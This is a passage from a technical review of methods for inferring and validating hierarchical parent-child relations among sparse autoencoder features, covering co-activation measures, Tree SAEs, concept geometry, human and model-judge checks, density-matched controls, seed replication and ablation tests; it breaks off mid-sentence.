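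The probe may also penalize general parents. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard way to fit a probe, gives a direction more weight if its average differs between the two groups of tokens, and less if it varies a lot within them. Suppose each concept adds its own perpendicular direction with strength 1, and there is random noise with a variance of 0.01 in every direction. "Dog" is present on 0.1% of tokens, and each parent covers all of them. Considering one parent at a time, the probe's similarity to the parent is:

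| Parent | Density | Similarity to the probe for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Mammal | 0.5% | 0.58 |
| Animal | 2% | 0.32 |
| Noun | 20% | 0.05 |

All three links are correct, but the score falls as the parent becomes more common, because a direction found on many other tokens is less useful for distinguishing dog tokens from others. Lift penalizes general parents in much the same way. A meaningless feature with a density of 20% and the same strength would also score 0.05, so a low score for a dense feature may reflect its density rather than a lack of meaning. The exact numbers depend on the noise and on how the researcher trains the probe.

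The result also depends on how high a score has to be. For their main comparison, Cao and colleagues count a pair as hierarchical if both decoder directions are among the five features most similar to the probe. Ranking features avoids setting a threshold on the cosine, but the theory gives no reason to choose five. The child takes one place, which leaves four for parents, grandparents, near-duplicates and features such as "Mon". Adding a second "dog" feature to the dictionary could push "animal" out of the top five without changing how "dog" and "animal" are related. A top-five limit is also stricter in a dictionary of 49,000 features than in one of 6,000, and Cao and colleagues trained SAEs of both sizes.

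### Building both conditions into an SAE

The Tree SAE divides its features into layers and assigns each feature a parent in an earlier layer, or no parent at all. Its gate is the rule described earlier, under which a child can't fire without its parent. To encourage the reconstruction condition, the training loss adds up the errors after each layer:

Σ ‖x̂₁ + … + x̂ₗ − x‖², summed over layers l

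Here x̂ₗ is the contribution of layer l. The early layers have to approximate the activation on their own, so the loss is lower when a parent points towards its children's concepts. With an ordinary loss, the child could reconstruct its concept alone, and an unrelated parent could serve only as its gate.

Cao and colleagues support this with an analysis of one parent, one child and one concept, showing that the layered loss favours a parent aligned with the concept. In this simple setting, however, the loss is lowest when the parent copies the concept exactly and the child contributes nothing. The need for a parent to serve several children presumably prevents this in a real SAE.

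During training, an algorithm periodically moves inactive children to parents with a high total reconstruction error on the tokens where those parents fire. This keeps more features in use, but it also directs children to dense parents. If the error per token were the same everywhere, a parent that fires on 20% of tokens would be due about 200 times as many children as one that fires on 0.1%. This bias may partly explain why the meaningless dense feature covers so many children.

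Cao and colleagues trained tree SAEs with two and four layers on GPT-2 small, each with 24,576 features. They compared these with TopK, Matryoshka and matching-pursuit SAEs, the last of which select features one at a time to fit what the earlier ones left unexplained. They sampled 100 parents from the denser half of each dictionary and checked how many parent-child pairs met the top-five criterion. Tree SAEs did substantially better than the others, whether the pairs came from the tree or from masked cosine similarity. The tree's pairs were slightly more accurate.

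This comparison favours Tree SAEs because their training loss encourages the property that the criterion measures, and it doesn't show that people would find more of the links meaningful. Other results suggest that the tree structure does little harm to quality. Tree SAEs roughly matched Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and reconstructed activations better, although matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed them best. Siblings fired together less than 3% of the time on average. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that many Tree SAE features never fire and that some pairs still violate the reconstruction condition.

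They also tested four versions of masked cosine similarity on the Tree SAEs. The best version ignored activation strength and didn't scale by maximum activations, which makes it almost the same as ordinary confidence. The worst did both, as Bussmann and colleagues do, so at least by this criterion, these refinements made the links less accurate.

### The geometry of hierarchical concepts

The idea that a child's direction should contain its parent's has a theoretical basis in work on how language models choose the next word. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, study the final step, where the model scores each token y by multiplying a vector for the context with a vector g(y) for the token. Adding a vector a to the context vector changes the log-odds between two tokens by

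a · (g(y₁) − g(y₀))

If a represents "animal" and nothing more specific, adding it should make animal words more likely without favouring "dog" over "cat". All animal words must therefore have the same product with a. From this, Park and colleagues work out how long the vector for each concept should be, and prove that

a · (m − a) = 0

where m is the vector for "mammal". The "mammal" vector is the "animal" vector plus a perpendicular part that distinguishes mammals from other animals.

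This fits well with the reconstruction condition. If an SAE's parent points along a and its child along m − a, the decoder directions don't overlap, but the true direction for "mammal", m, overlaps with both. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson et al., 2025) builds this geometry into an SAE by giving each general feature its own small SAE for more specific ones. This SAE reconstructs activations better than a TopK SAE. One of its general features responds to marriage and has more specific features for engagement and divorce under it. These features belong to the same topic, but a divorce is not a kind of marriage.

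Park and colleagues tested their prediction on 593 noun categories from WordNet, using the language model Gemma 2B. The cosine between a parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was close to 0, as predicted. It was far from 0 when they replaced the parent with a random category.

However, inclusion alone can produce this result. Park and colleagues formally define one category as subordinate to another if the second contains all the words in the first. Xiong objects that this definition is purely extensional. It would make a category containing "dog", "sandwich" and "running" subordinate to one containing those words plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond". When Park and colleagues shuffled the token vectors, which in effect creates nonsense categories of this kind, the cosine was still close to 0.

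Suppose the token vectors are perpendicular to each other and each has squared length D. Suppose also that a category's vector is the average of its words' vectors, and that the parent has N words, including all of the child's. The inner product of the child's vector with the parent's is then D/N, and so is the inner product of the parent's vector with itself. The difference between these two products is therefore 0, whatever the words mean.

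*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a LessWrong post, makes a similar criticism. It reports the same patterns for nonsense categories and even for untrained token vectors. This happens partly because the method first rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, which makes most of them nearly perpendicular.

In reply to an earlier version of the post, Park pointed to a stricter control. The researchers estimated each category's vector from a separate random 70% of its words, so the parent's sample no longer included every word in the child's. The cosine then moved to around −0.2 with shuffled vectors but stayed close to 0 with the real ones. This is good evidence that some of the geometry reflects meaning. The control is less informative for very general parents, because the expected cosine for averages of random vectors is −0.24 if the parent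 has twice as many words as the child, but only −0.07 if it has twenty times as many.

These results are also hard to transfer to SAE features. The rescaling works only at the model's final layer, but researchers usually train SAEs on earlier ones. The method also needs concepts that the model can express as single tokens. Sakata and colleagues note that this rules out links such as the one from "Babe Ruth" to "baseball player". *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* attributes this geometry to which words appear together. If that is right, directions and firing counts both partly reflect word co-occurrence, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than two independent tests would provide.

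## How often inferred hierarchies survive independent checks

If directions and firing counts both reflect which words appear together, a check on an inferred hierarchy needs another source of evidence, such as a known taxonomy, a panel of people, or a language model that reads examples of what each feature responds to. Four studies from 2026 ran such checks, with results ranging from mostly good to very poor. In the strictest test, most features had a very general parent, and 3% of the links to such parents were is-a relations, compared with 70% of the links to specific parents.

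### Ordering features by the inputs they cover

Zhang and colleagues, who ran that test, order features with formal concept analysis, the method Xiong used to define concepts by both their objects and their attributes. Here the objects are inputs and the attributes are features. For a set of inputs A and a set of features M,

f(A) = the features that fire on every input in A

g(M) = the inputs on which every feature in M fires

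A formal concept is a pair (A, M) with f(A) = M and g(M) = A. M contains exactly the features that fire on every input in A, and A contains exactly the inputs that activate every feature in M. If a dictionary has only two features, "animal", which fires on ten tokens, and "dog", which fires on three of those ten, then the three tokens and both features form one formal concept, and the ten tokens and "animal" form another. The first concept lies below the second because its tokens are a subset of the second's. Formal concepts ordered this way form a lattice, in which one concept can have several parents. The feature sets M are the closed sets that Zaki used to shorten lists of rules.

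Exact intersections fail on real SAEs because of small exceptions. For each letter of the alphabet, Zhang and colleagues selected every feature that fires on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter, then found the set of tokens on which all of these features fire. In 84% of cases for TopK SAEs and 99% for ReLU SAEs, this set contained less than 70% of the letter's tokens.

They therefore work mostly with single features. A feature c lies below a feature p if p fires on at least 70% of the inputs that activate c. If several features qualify as p, the one with the lowest density is c's "upper feature". This is the implication test with a threshold of 0.7, plus a rule for choosing one parent. Like choosing the highest lift, this rule favours more specific parents.

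The inputs were 168,964 tokens from the vocabulary of Gemma 2 2B, all made up of English letters. Each token came after two lines of examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T". The researchers recorded which features fired on the token in 36 public SAEs. Each SAE had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features and an L0 between 18 and 694. The researchers chose features using 80% of the tokens and tested them on the rest.

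### Specific parents and very general ones

To test whether a child feature is a kind of its parent, Zhang and colleagues used Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model from Anthropic. For each feature, they gave the model 30 tokens that activate it and 30 that don't, and the model wrote a rule of at most 20 words to tell them apart. In a separate query, they gave it only the rule and held-out tokens, and it picked the tokens that fit. A pair passed if the child's tokens fit the parent's rule and the parent's other tokens didn't fit the child's rule.

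| Parent's density | Pairs tested | Pairs that passed | Child's tokens that fit the parent's rule | Parent's other tokens that fit the parent's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 40 | 70% | 81% | 35% |
| 1–10% | 37 | 32% | 54% | 31% |
| Over 10% | 37 | 3% | 23% | 17% |

Features for Reuters and CNN, for example, both had a news media feature as their parent. But 87% of all children had a parent with a density above 10%. If the tested pairs are typical, only about 7% to 12% of all links would pass, even though every link has a confidence of at least 0.7.

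The researchers also replaced each parent with another feature of about the same density. None of these control pairs passed, which rules out the possibility that the language model accepts any parent that is general enough. The control is less informative about false parents that pass the implication test, because a random feature of the same density usually won't cover the child at all.

The 70% comes from 40 pairs, so the true share could be anywhere from 55% to 82%. The table's last column is another reason for caution. Even for specific parents, only 35% of the tokens the parent doesn't share with the child fit the parent's rule, so the rule often describes the shared tokens much better than the rest.

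For very general parents, the low pass rate may partly reflect bad rules. Only 17% of such a parent's other tokens fit its rule, compared with 10% of tokens on which neither feature fired. A rule this poor barely describes what the parent responds to, and 30 examples may be too few to summarise a feature that fires on a tenth of the vocabulary. Even among randomly chosen features, only 26% had a rule that worked well on held-out tokens. The 3% pass rate therefore shows that these links are mostly useless as labelled is-a relations, but some parents might have a meaning that the model failed to describe.

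High lift didn't guarantee a shared meaning. Zhang and colleagues examined 120 pairs of features with a lift of at least five, meaning the two features fired together at least five times as often as chance predicts. For 31% of the pairs, a short rule was a good description of the tokens on which both features fired. In six pairs, a language model found no pattern, even when the features fired together 18 times as often as expected.

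### Known hierarchies rarely reappear

The same study also searched the features for 1,628 known concepts, including first letters, prefixes of two or three letters, and lists of words such as weekdays and months. For each concept, Zhang and colleagues found the lowest-density feature that fires on at least 70% of the concept's tokens. They treated the concept as having no feature of its own if no feature met that threshold or if the one they found fired on more than half of all tokens.

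They then checked 1,614 pairs in which one concept contains the other, as "starts with s" contains "starts with st", to see whether the two concepts' features nest the same way. Across 36 SAEs, this gives 58,104 cases. As a control, they replaced some of the narrower concepts with random subsets of the broader one.

| Narrower and broader concept | Nested | Same feature for both | Not nested | Nested in reverse | No feature for the broader concept |
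|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-letter prefix, first letter | 0.3% | 38.2% | 26.8% | 0.3% | 34.3% |
| Random tokens with that letter, first letter | 0.1% | 64.1% | 1.4% | 0.2% | 34.3% |
| Word list, group of lists (such as weekdays, time) | 12.4% | 20.7% | 59.8% | 0.5% | 6.6% |
| Random words from the group, group of lists | 0.8% | 79.0% | 13.4% | 0.3% | 6.6% |
| All 58,104 cases | 0.8% | 39.4% | 29.3% | 0.4% | 30.1% |

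The 0.8% figure overstates the failure. If one feature serves both "w" and "wa", the dictionary lacks a separate feature for "wa", but that doesn't contradict the known hierarchy. The clearest contradictions are the 29% of cases in which each concept has its own feature and neither feature contains the other. This rarely happened with random subsets of a letter, so it isn't just a side effect of the method.

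When the broader concept had a feature, that feature fired on at least 70% of the narrower concept's tokens in 78% to 98% of cases, depending on the kind of concept, so it usually wasn't the problem. The problem was that the narrower concept often had a smaller feature elsewhere.

This happens because the features don't closely match the human concepts. Only 5% of letters had a feature that was mostly about tokens starting with that letter. More often, the letter's feature fired on nearly all of those tokens but covered 2.7 times as many tokens in total. The feature for "b", for instance, also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". Zhang and colleagues describe such features as roughly "the letter near the start". A token starting with "tw" therefore activates the "t" feature and often the "w" feature. In one SAE, the "w" feature was the smaller of the two, so "tw" ended up under "w", even though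 only 6% of the tokens in the "w" feature also activated the "t" feature.

Something similar happened with word lists. Weekdays and months had features of their own, but these mostly lay outside the feature for the group "time". However, the group's feature is just the smallest one that fires on 70% of the group's words, so it may not represent time.

The 70% is the share of inferred links to a specific parent that are right, while the 0.8% is the share of known relations that appear as inferred links, so the two figures don't conflict. Both come from single tokens in a fixed prompt, so they mainly concern spelling and word meaning and don't measure how often features for topics or grammar would nest in ordinary text.

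### The same letters at different levels of sparsity

An SAE's L0, the number of features that fire per token, can also change confidence greatly. Zhang and colleagues compared TopK SAEs that each had about 65,000 features but different L0s. For each letter, they used a linear probe to choose a parent feature, and counted any other feature as a child if at least half of its tokens belonged to that letter.

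| L0 | Confidence from child to parent | Share of the parent's tokens that start with the letter | Letters for which the parent fires on at least half of the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.3 |
| 160 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 1.0 |
| 640 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 8.9 |

The figures are averages over the 26 letters. At an L0 of 40, a parent feature is fairly precise but misses many of its children's tokens, largely because of absorption. At 640, it covers almost all of them but also fires on at least half the tokens of nearly nine letters. The parent of an "st" feature could then be mistaken for the parent of features for many other letters. A researcher who chose the SAE with the highest confidence would pick the one whose parent features are least informative about the letter.

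The parent's encoder score helps explain the low confidence at low L0. On tokens where a child fired and its parent didn't, the parent's score was above zero 85% to 96% of the time in the sparsest TopK SAEs (K = 20), compared with only 2% to 12% for a random feature. The parent was therefore responding to the token, but other features scored higher. It usually ranked far below the top K, with a median rank between 500 and 2,900 when K was 80 or more.

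Zhang and colleagues also question whether absorbing features, which fire in place of a parent feature, are really its children. They found 7,067 absorbing features, and none lay below the parent it replaced. One was a feature for the letter sequence "st", which fired instead of the "s" feature on tokens such as "stasis" but also fired on "RestController". About half of the tokens on which absorbing features fired didn't start with the parent's letter. The method partly explains why none lay below its parent, since a feature that fires where the parent doesn't is less likely to share 70% of its tokens with the parent. But the finding does suggest that some missing links were never clean parent-child pairs.

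### A hierarchy from concepts that aren't nested

A separate experiment shows that an SAE can produce an apparent hierarchy even when the concepts in its training data have none. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on points in a plane that formed 12 partly overlapping clusters. Each cluster represented one concept, and none contained another.

Each cluster C had a set of features that fired on every training point in C, and a region where all those features fired together. Regions for clusters near the centre covered 92% to 95% of the neighbouring cluster farther out, while regions for the outer clusters covered only 70% to 73% of the neighbouring cluster closer in. Someone who saw only the firing counts could conclude that the inner clusters were parents of the outer ones.

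This is probably because a ReLU feature fires everywhere on one side of a straight line. If an inner cluster is on the active side, anything farther out in the same direction is often on that side too. The effect may be weaker in the thousands of dimensions of a language model, where two concepts are less likely to lie in the same direction. Even so, a one-way pattern of inclusion does not prove that the concepts themselves are nested.

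### Six types of SAE on the same images

Grandien and colleagues tested whether the type of SAE matters for images. They trained six types on image representations from three models: CLIP, which learns to match images with captions; DINOv2, which learns from images alone; and Gemma 4 E2B, a Google language model that also accepts images. For Gemma, they used activations at image positions in a late layer of the language model itself. They set seven requirements for a meaningful hierarchy and measured each as follows.

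| Requirement | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | How similar are the images that activate a feature? |
| Abstractness | Are the child's images more similar to one another than the parent's are? |
| Sibling similarity | Do features with the same parent respond to similar images? |
| Activation implication | How often does the parent fire when the child does? |
| Activation dominance | When both fire, is the parent at least as strong as the child? |
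| Frequent refinement | When the parent fires, how often does at least one child fire? |
| Conditional correlation | When children fire, is the parent stronger if its strongest child is stronger? |

Five of the six types don't come with links, so the researchers inferred them from weighted confidence and then cleaned up the graph as described earlier. These results are for CLIP, averaged over three training runs, with roots counted as the first level.

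| Type of SAE | Features in the graph | Links | Features at the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 3,011 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE (a different sparsity penalty for each group of features) | 974 | 2,641 | 3 |
| Matryoshka with nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 1,683 | 2 |
| Matryoshka with nested sparsity levels | 3,341 | 6,170 | 1,147 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H-SAE (built-in links) | 6,137 | 5,776 | 0 |

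Most of the graphs have little below the second level. Only the Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity levels, which learns to reconstruct each image with several different numbers of active features, produced a substantially deeper graph. Even in that graph, specificity differed clearly only between the first two levels, and features farther down were about equally specific.

The matching-pursuit SAE produced an empty graph, although it reconstructed the CLIP representations best, leaving about 6% of the variance unexplained compared with 11% to 14% for the others. Grandien and colleagues think the graph is empty because matching pursuit selects features one at a time. Once "dog" has explained part of an image, a similar feature such as "animal" has less left to explain and may not fire. Other SAEs yielded plausible hierarchies from the same representations, so the implication test depends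 on how an SAE divides reconstruction among its features, and the empty graph doesn't show that CLIP lacks hierarchical concepts.

Replacing confidence with masked cosine similarity gave the matching-pursuit SAE a graph with about 500 features. But parents in that graph fired on only 12% of the images that activated their children, and the child was more specific than the parent in only 3% of links.

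### Good co-activation without meaning

Grandien and colleagues trained a version of H-SAE, the two-level design by Muchane and colleagues described earlier, with 361 parents and 16 children per parent. A child could fire only if its parent was selected, so parents and children consistently fired together. But the abstractness score was close to zero, whereas random pairs would score 0.5.

The main failure was the quality of the child features, as the researchers also conclude. One parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, and another to the environment and pollution, but their children had no clear connection with these themes. The images for some children had nothing obvious in common, and the abstractness score treats such features as very general because their images aren't similar to one another. The example images therefore suggest that a score near zero reflects poor child features,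 although its literal meaning is that the children are almost always more general than their parents.

The result shows that child features can be meaningless even when the design enforces co-activation with their parents, but it doesn't show that H-SAE fails everywhere. Muchane and colleagues found sensible groups of features in a language model, and the design may work less well on image representations or with these training settings.

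The abstractness score seems reasonable for clean concepts. On the known class hierarchy of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, 94% of children scored as more specific than their parents. But the score can't detect an unrelated parent. A feature that fires on almost every image covers very varied images, so any coherent child will look more specific. A link from "dog" to such a feature would therefore pass. The baseline of 0.5 doesn't correct for this, because it is only appropriate when parents and children have similar scores to begin with. A better baseline would use random parents with the same density as the real ones.

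An ordinary TopK SAE scored well on abstractness and sibling similarity, but its parents and children often differed in strength, and children rarely fired when their parents did. In every type of SAE, some parents became weaker as their children became stronger, as expected from soft absorption. Changing the confidence threshold affected the size of the graphs but mostly left the ranking of the SAEs unchanged.

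One group of bird features in the best Matryoshka SAE also included angels, probably because of their wings. Another parent, "pool", had children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. CLIP places these different scenes close together because it learned from captions, where they share a word. A third parent seemed to respond to birds in flight against open sky, while its children included pictures of the moon and of plants. These features often fire on the same images, but no single concept covers them all.

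### Human ratings of image features

Wittenmayer and colleagues obtained much better results with human raters, whom they recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They first tested whether individual features made sense. For each of 908 features, raters saw the five images that activated it most, with the active regions highlighted, and scored their consistency from 1 to 5. Raters judged more than half of the features to be mostly or completely consistent, and over 80% of the ratings were at least "somewhat consistent".

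To check the hierarchy, the researchers sampled 990 parent-child links, spread evenly over five bands of activation frequency. Five people were to rate how related the two features in each link were, after seeing the top three images for each feature. Raters scored most links as "mostly" or "fully" related.

Raters also saw 110 random pairs of unlinked features. The researchers drew these pairs from the whole dictionary and didn't match them to the real parents by density. They used the pairs mainly to detect careless raters, and excluded anyone who rated a random pair above 3 out of 5. This removed every rating above 3 from the random pairs, so their scores can't serve as a fair baseline for the real links.

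The study gives good evidence that most of the links connect related features, but relatedness is a weak test of hierarchy. A racket and a tennis court are related, but neither is a kind of the other. A rater could also give a pair of near-duplicates the top score.

Wittenmayer and colleagues tested the direction of the links separately, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. The model was given the top five images for each feature, and its answer matched the inferred direction for 79.79% of pairs whose features were consistent and related. Chance would give 50%. The result is useful, but it leaves out pairs that failed either criterion, and about a fifth of the pairs tested still seemed to point the wrong way. It would also help to know how often the feature that looks more general is just the one with more varied images, since frequent features tend to have more varied images.

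### Training parents and children together

HSAE, the jointly trained series of SAEs by Luo and colleagues, is a different design from H-SAE despite the name. To make its parent-child links meaningful, it adds a penalty for each parent p:

‖f_p(x) − Σ f_c(x)‖²

Here f_p(x) is the parent's contribution to the reconstruction (its activation times its decoder direction), and the sum runs over its children. The penalty is zero if the children together contribute exactly what the parent does. During training, HSAE also randomly replaces some parents' contributions with those of their children, to make the two interchangeable.

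For comparison, the researchers separately trained ordinary SAEs of the same sizes, then linked their features by similarity, as in HSAE. The table gives the average confidence from child to parent.

| Language model and layer | L0 | HSAE | Separately trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | 50 | 0.752 | 0.651 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 50 | 0.769 | 0.662 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 100 | 0.747 | 0.619 |
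| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 50 | 0.800 | 0.729 |
| Qwen3 4B, layer 18 | 50 | 0.347 | 0.309 |

HSAE does better in every row, partly because its penalty increases whenever a parent fires without its children or a child without its parent. The links in the separately trained SAEs are in some ways more interesting, because no penalty tied those features together. The researchers matched them by encoder direction, yet parents in Gemma still fired on about two-thirds of their children's tokens. However, encoder similarity and co-activation aren't independent measures, since features with similar encoder directions tend to fire on the same tokens.

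Chance is unlikely to explain the Gemma results. The smallest dictionary has 2,048 features and an L0 of 50, so the average feature fires on 2.4% of tokens, and an unrelated parent of that density would have a confidence of about 0.024. An average could still include a minority of links to dense, unrelated parents. Luo and colleagues don't compare their links with random parents of equal density. In Qwen3 4B, the typical parent was inactive on almost two-thirds of the tokens where its child was active.

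To check whether paired features were related in meaning, the researchers used another language model, Qwen3-Max, to classify 5,000 pairs. For each feature, the model received ten of the strongest examples and five more sampled in proportion to activation. It classified whether one feature's concept was a subset or a more specific version of the other's. HSAE pairs met this criterion more often than pairs from the separately trained SAEs.

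This question is closer to testing an is-a relation than the one about relatedness. But the judge didn't have to say which feature was the parent, so a reversed link could pass. Two versions of the same feature might pass too, since every set is a subset of itself. Such near-duplicates could be common here, because each dictionary is only twice the size of the one before and has the same L0. The average parent therefore fires only about twice as often as the average child, and at layer 13, children in HSAE fired on an average of 43% of the tokens where their parents fired.

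### Why the results differ

The studies differ in what counts as an input, what the judge had to decide and what the researchers compared the links with.

| Study | One input | Question | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | A vocabulary token in a fixed prompt | Do the rules for the two features nest on held-out tokens? | Other parents of equal density |
| Grandien and colleagues | A whole image, or a patch for Gemma 4 | Are the child's images more alike than the parent's? | Expected score for random pairs |
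| Wittenmayer and colleagues | An image patch | How related are the two features? | Unlinked pairs |
| Luo and colleagues | A token in running text | Is one concept a more specific version of the other? | Links between separately trained SAEs |

Parent density probably accounts for much of the gap. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the pass rate fell from 70% to 3% as parents became more common. In their SAEs with 4,000 features and an L0 of 640, the average feature fires on about 16% of tokens, so nearly any child can be matched to a general parent. The average density in the image SAE of Wittenmayer and colleagues is only about 0.15%, so high confidence is much less likely to arise by chance.

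But L0 alone doesn't explain the differences. Confidence rose sharply with L0 for the letter features but fell slightly as L0 rose from 50 to 100 in both kinds of SAE that Luo and colleagues trained. This is probably because the parents differ. The letter study looked for a parent for a fixed human concept, and that parent became broader as L0 rose. Luo and colleagues matched each child to a similar feature, so the match could change as the dictionaries did.

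Whether an SAE is trained on image patches or whole images also matters. Wittenmayer and colleagues used a Matryoshka SAE, which has nested dictionaries, on image patches, and raters found most of its links sensible. Grandien and colleagues trained the same general type on whole-image representations from CLIP, and its abstractness score was close to random. One possible reason is that features for objects that merely appear in the same photograph can fire together in a whole-image SAE. This can't be the only reason, because Grandien and colleagues found broadly similar trends for patches from Gemma 4. The SAE that people rated also had a much lower average density and used patch representations smoothed to make similar regions more alike.

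The examples the judges saw also affected the outcome. Human raters saw only the strongest activations, and Qwen3-Max saw mostly strong ones. Strong activations usually match a feature's label best. Claude Haiku 5.5's rules had to work for any token on which a feature fired, however weakly. This makes the rule test harder to pass but also closer to what the implication test counts.

The checks test different things, which would be enough to produce different results for the same link. Suppose a "field" feature fires on nearly every input where a "cow" feature does. People would probably call the two related. The abstractness score would accept "field" as the parent if its images were more varied than those for "cow". But a judge asked whether a cow is a kind of field should say no, and images of cows shouldn't fit a good rule for fields.

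## A stronger set of criteria, applied to the example pairs

These checks test different things, so passing one doesn't show that a link is right. A better approach is to run several tests, roughly in order of increasing effort, and to make only those claims about a link whose tests it has passed. The sequence below combines eight tests from data mining and SAE research, but no study appears to have run all eight on one hierarchy.

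| Test | What the link must show | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The parent fires on at least 90% of the child's inputs, and much more often there than its density predicts | The child's firing set lies mostly inside the parent's, and density doesn't explain it |
| Significance | The result survives correction for every pair searched and comes from many documents | The overlap isn't luck |
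| Context | The overlap also exceeds chance within separate types of text | The features share more than a topic or format |
| Asymmetry | The child fires on only a minority of the parent's inputs | The parent is broader, not a duplicate |
| Improvement | The child predicts the parent better than an intermediate feature does | The link adds something to the graph |
| Meaning | Directions and blind judges connect the two features more than they connect matched controls | The concepts are related in the way the link implies |
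| Replication | The link recurs on new text and in SAEs trained from other random seeds | The link doesn't depend on one sample or one dictionary |
| Effect | Changing the parent inside the model changes its children's outputs in the predicted way | The model uses the relation |

For coverage, the certainty factor, which is the share of expected exceptions that don't occur, is a useful measure alongside confidence. A minimum of 0.8, for example, removes parents that are simply active everywhere without penalizing dense parents that cover the child almost perfectly. For significance, the p-value should be small, and the lower end of a 95% interval for confidence should also exceed a set minimum, as Peng and colleagues require.

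A link that fails the context test should be labeled rather than deleted, because the shared context may be the parent concept, just as "code" is the parent of "loop statement". The improvement test is likewise a way to choose which links to draw, not to determine whether they are true.

### The closest published sequence

*When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai et al., 2026) combines several of these tests. Its method, AG-SAE, alternates between training SAEs and inferring a graph in which a feature can have several parents or none. It scores each set of parents as a whole. All the parents must fire together on enough of the child's inputs, and their combined contribution to the reconstruction must resemble the child's. The set must also score higher than its smaller subsets, alternative sets and the option of no parents. The child must also improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents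 achieve, which excludes copies of the parents.

The researchers then froze the graph and checked a sample of its relations on new text. They tested whether the parents still predicted the child's contribution, whether the child still added something, and whether a language model that was not told which method had produced the relation judged it coherent. In Gemma 2 2B, 70% of AG-SAE's relations passed all three checks, compared with 41% in a graph built from ordinary SAEs with Bussmann and colleagues' scaled cosine.

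Part of AG-SAE's advantage comes from its training, which rewards properties that the first two checks measure. On the judge's verdict alone, AG-SAE led by 77% to 69% for children with one parent and by 75% to 58% for children with several. On a single fixed SAE, where training differences can't affect the result, scoring whole sets of parents instead of adding them one at a time raised the share of multi-parent relations that held up on new text from 35% to 66%.

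When a feature has several parents, the asymmetry test should compare it with each parent separately. In one example, a feature for appellants in court cases has three parents. It fires on 99% of the tokens where all three fire together, so comparing it with the parents' intersection would make it look like a duplicate. But it fires on at most 38% of any single parent's tokens.

Shen and colleagues also applied the method to biomedical text and to another language model, where 61% to 72% of relations passed. These results come from new graphs, so they show that the procedure works elsewhere but not that particular links recur. The researchers intervened on features for first letters, but not to test the study's parent-child links.

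### Controls matched on density

A judge's pass rate means little unless we know how often the same judge accepts false parents. Suppose a judge accepts a share a of the proposed links, a share b of false control links and a share s of links known to be true. If the judge accepts false proposals as often as controls, and true proposals as often as known links, the share t of proposals that are true satisfies

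a = ts + (1 − t)b

and therefore

t = (a − b) / (s − b)

With a = 0.70 and s = 0.95, t is 0.71 if the judge accepts 10% of controls, but only 0.44 if it accepts 50%. The controls must therefore resemble the proposed parents, especially in density, because almost any child can look like a special case of a parent that activates often.

Where possible, controls should also fire on about the same share of the child's activations as the proposed parent does. Random features of the same density rarely do. Suitable controls should be fairly easy to find for dense parents, but there may be none for rare parents, in which case the researcher should report that the control is weaker.

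Other properties may also need matching. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured how SAEs represent WordNet families, such as "fruit" and its kinds, and compared them with families whose children had been swapped for children from other families. The real families were clearly distinguishable from the swapped ones (p = 0.002), but the researchers note that they haven't yet matched frequency, decoder length, depth in the hierarchy and word similarity all at once.

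*HiPACE* also shows why researchers should choose a measure before seeing the results. Its first measure, chosen in advance, gave a correlation of +0.41 where the theory predicted −0.6 or lower, and family size explained much of the result. *HiPACE* then developed a new measure on one group of families and tested it, unchanged, on families that hadn't been used to develop it.

The judge should see weak firings as well as strong ones, and should have to say which feature is more general.

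### Replication across training seeds

An SAE retrained from a different random seed learns a somewhat different dictionary. Checking a link there requires finding counterparts of both features in the new dictionary and repeating the earlier tests on them.

Comparing decoder directions is not enough to find a feature's counterpart in another SAE. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained five SAEs from different seeds in each of three settings, using the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li paired features by decoder direction, removed each feature and its match in turn, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the setting. No pair passed when one SAE had random decoder directions or when Li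 shuffled the matches.

A cheaper check compares what the two features add to the activations:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

c is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between the two features' activations across inputs, and r is the ratio of their overall activation strengths. Li requires an error of at most 0.25. Two equally strong features with c = 0.96 and ρ = 0.90 fail with an error of 0.27, even though their directions are almost the same.

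These results concern single features, but a link recurs only if both of its features do. If parents and children recurred independently at Li's rates, only 1% to 49% of links would recur. The true figure could be higher if related features tend to recur together. A link that doesn't recur could still be correct, because the new SAE may divide the same concepts differently, but it would be weak evidence about how the model itself is organized.

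### What changing a parent should do

Geometry and replication can't show that the model uses a relation. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that a decoder direction can match a true feature even if the SAE's encoder never activates it when that feature is present. Finding out what a feature does requires an intervention.

The basic intervention is ablation, which subtracts the parent's contribution from the model's activation h on each input and runs the later layers on what remains:

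h ← h − p(x)d_p

Here p(x) is the parent's activation and d_p is its decoder direction. Everything else stays the same, so any change in the output comes from removing the parent's contribution. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) makes the same point about a similar single-feature intervention.

A drop in performance on dog prompts after ablating "animal" isn't enough, however. Any feature that fires on dog tokens contributes something to them, whether or not it is a parent of "dog". The prompts therefore have to separate what dogs share with other animals (they breathe) from what is specific to dogs (they bark). If the model uses the hierarchy, we would expect these results:

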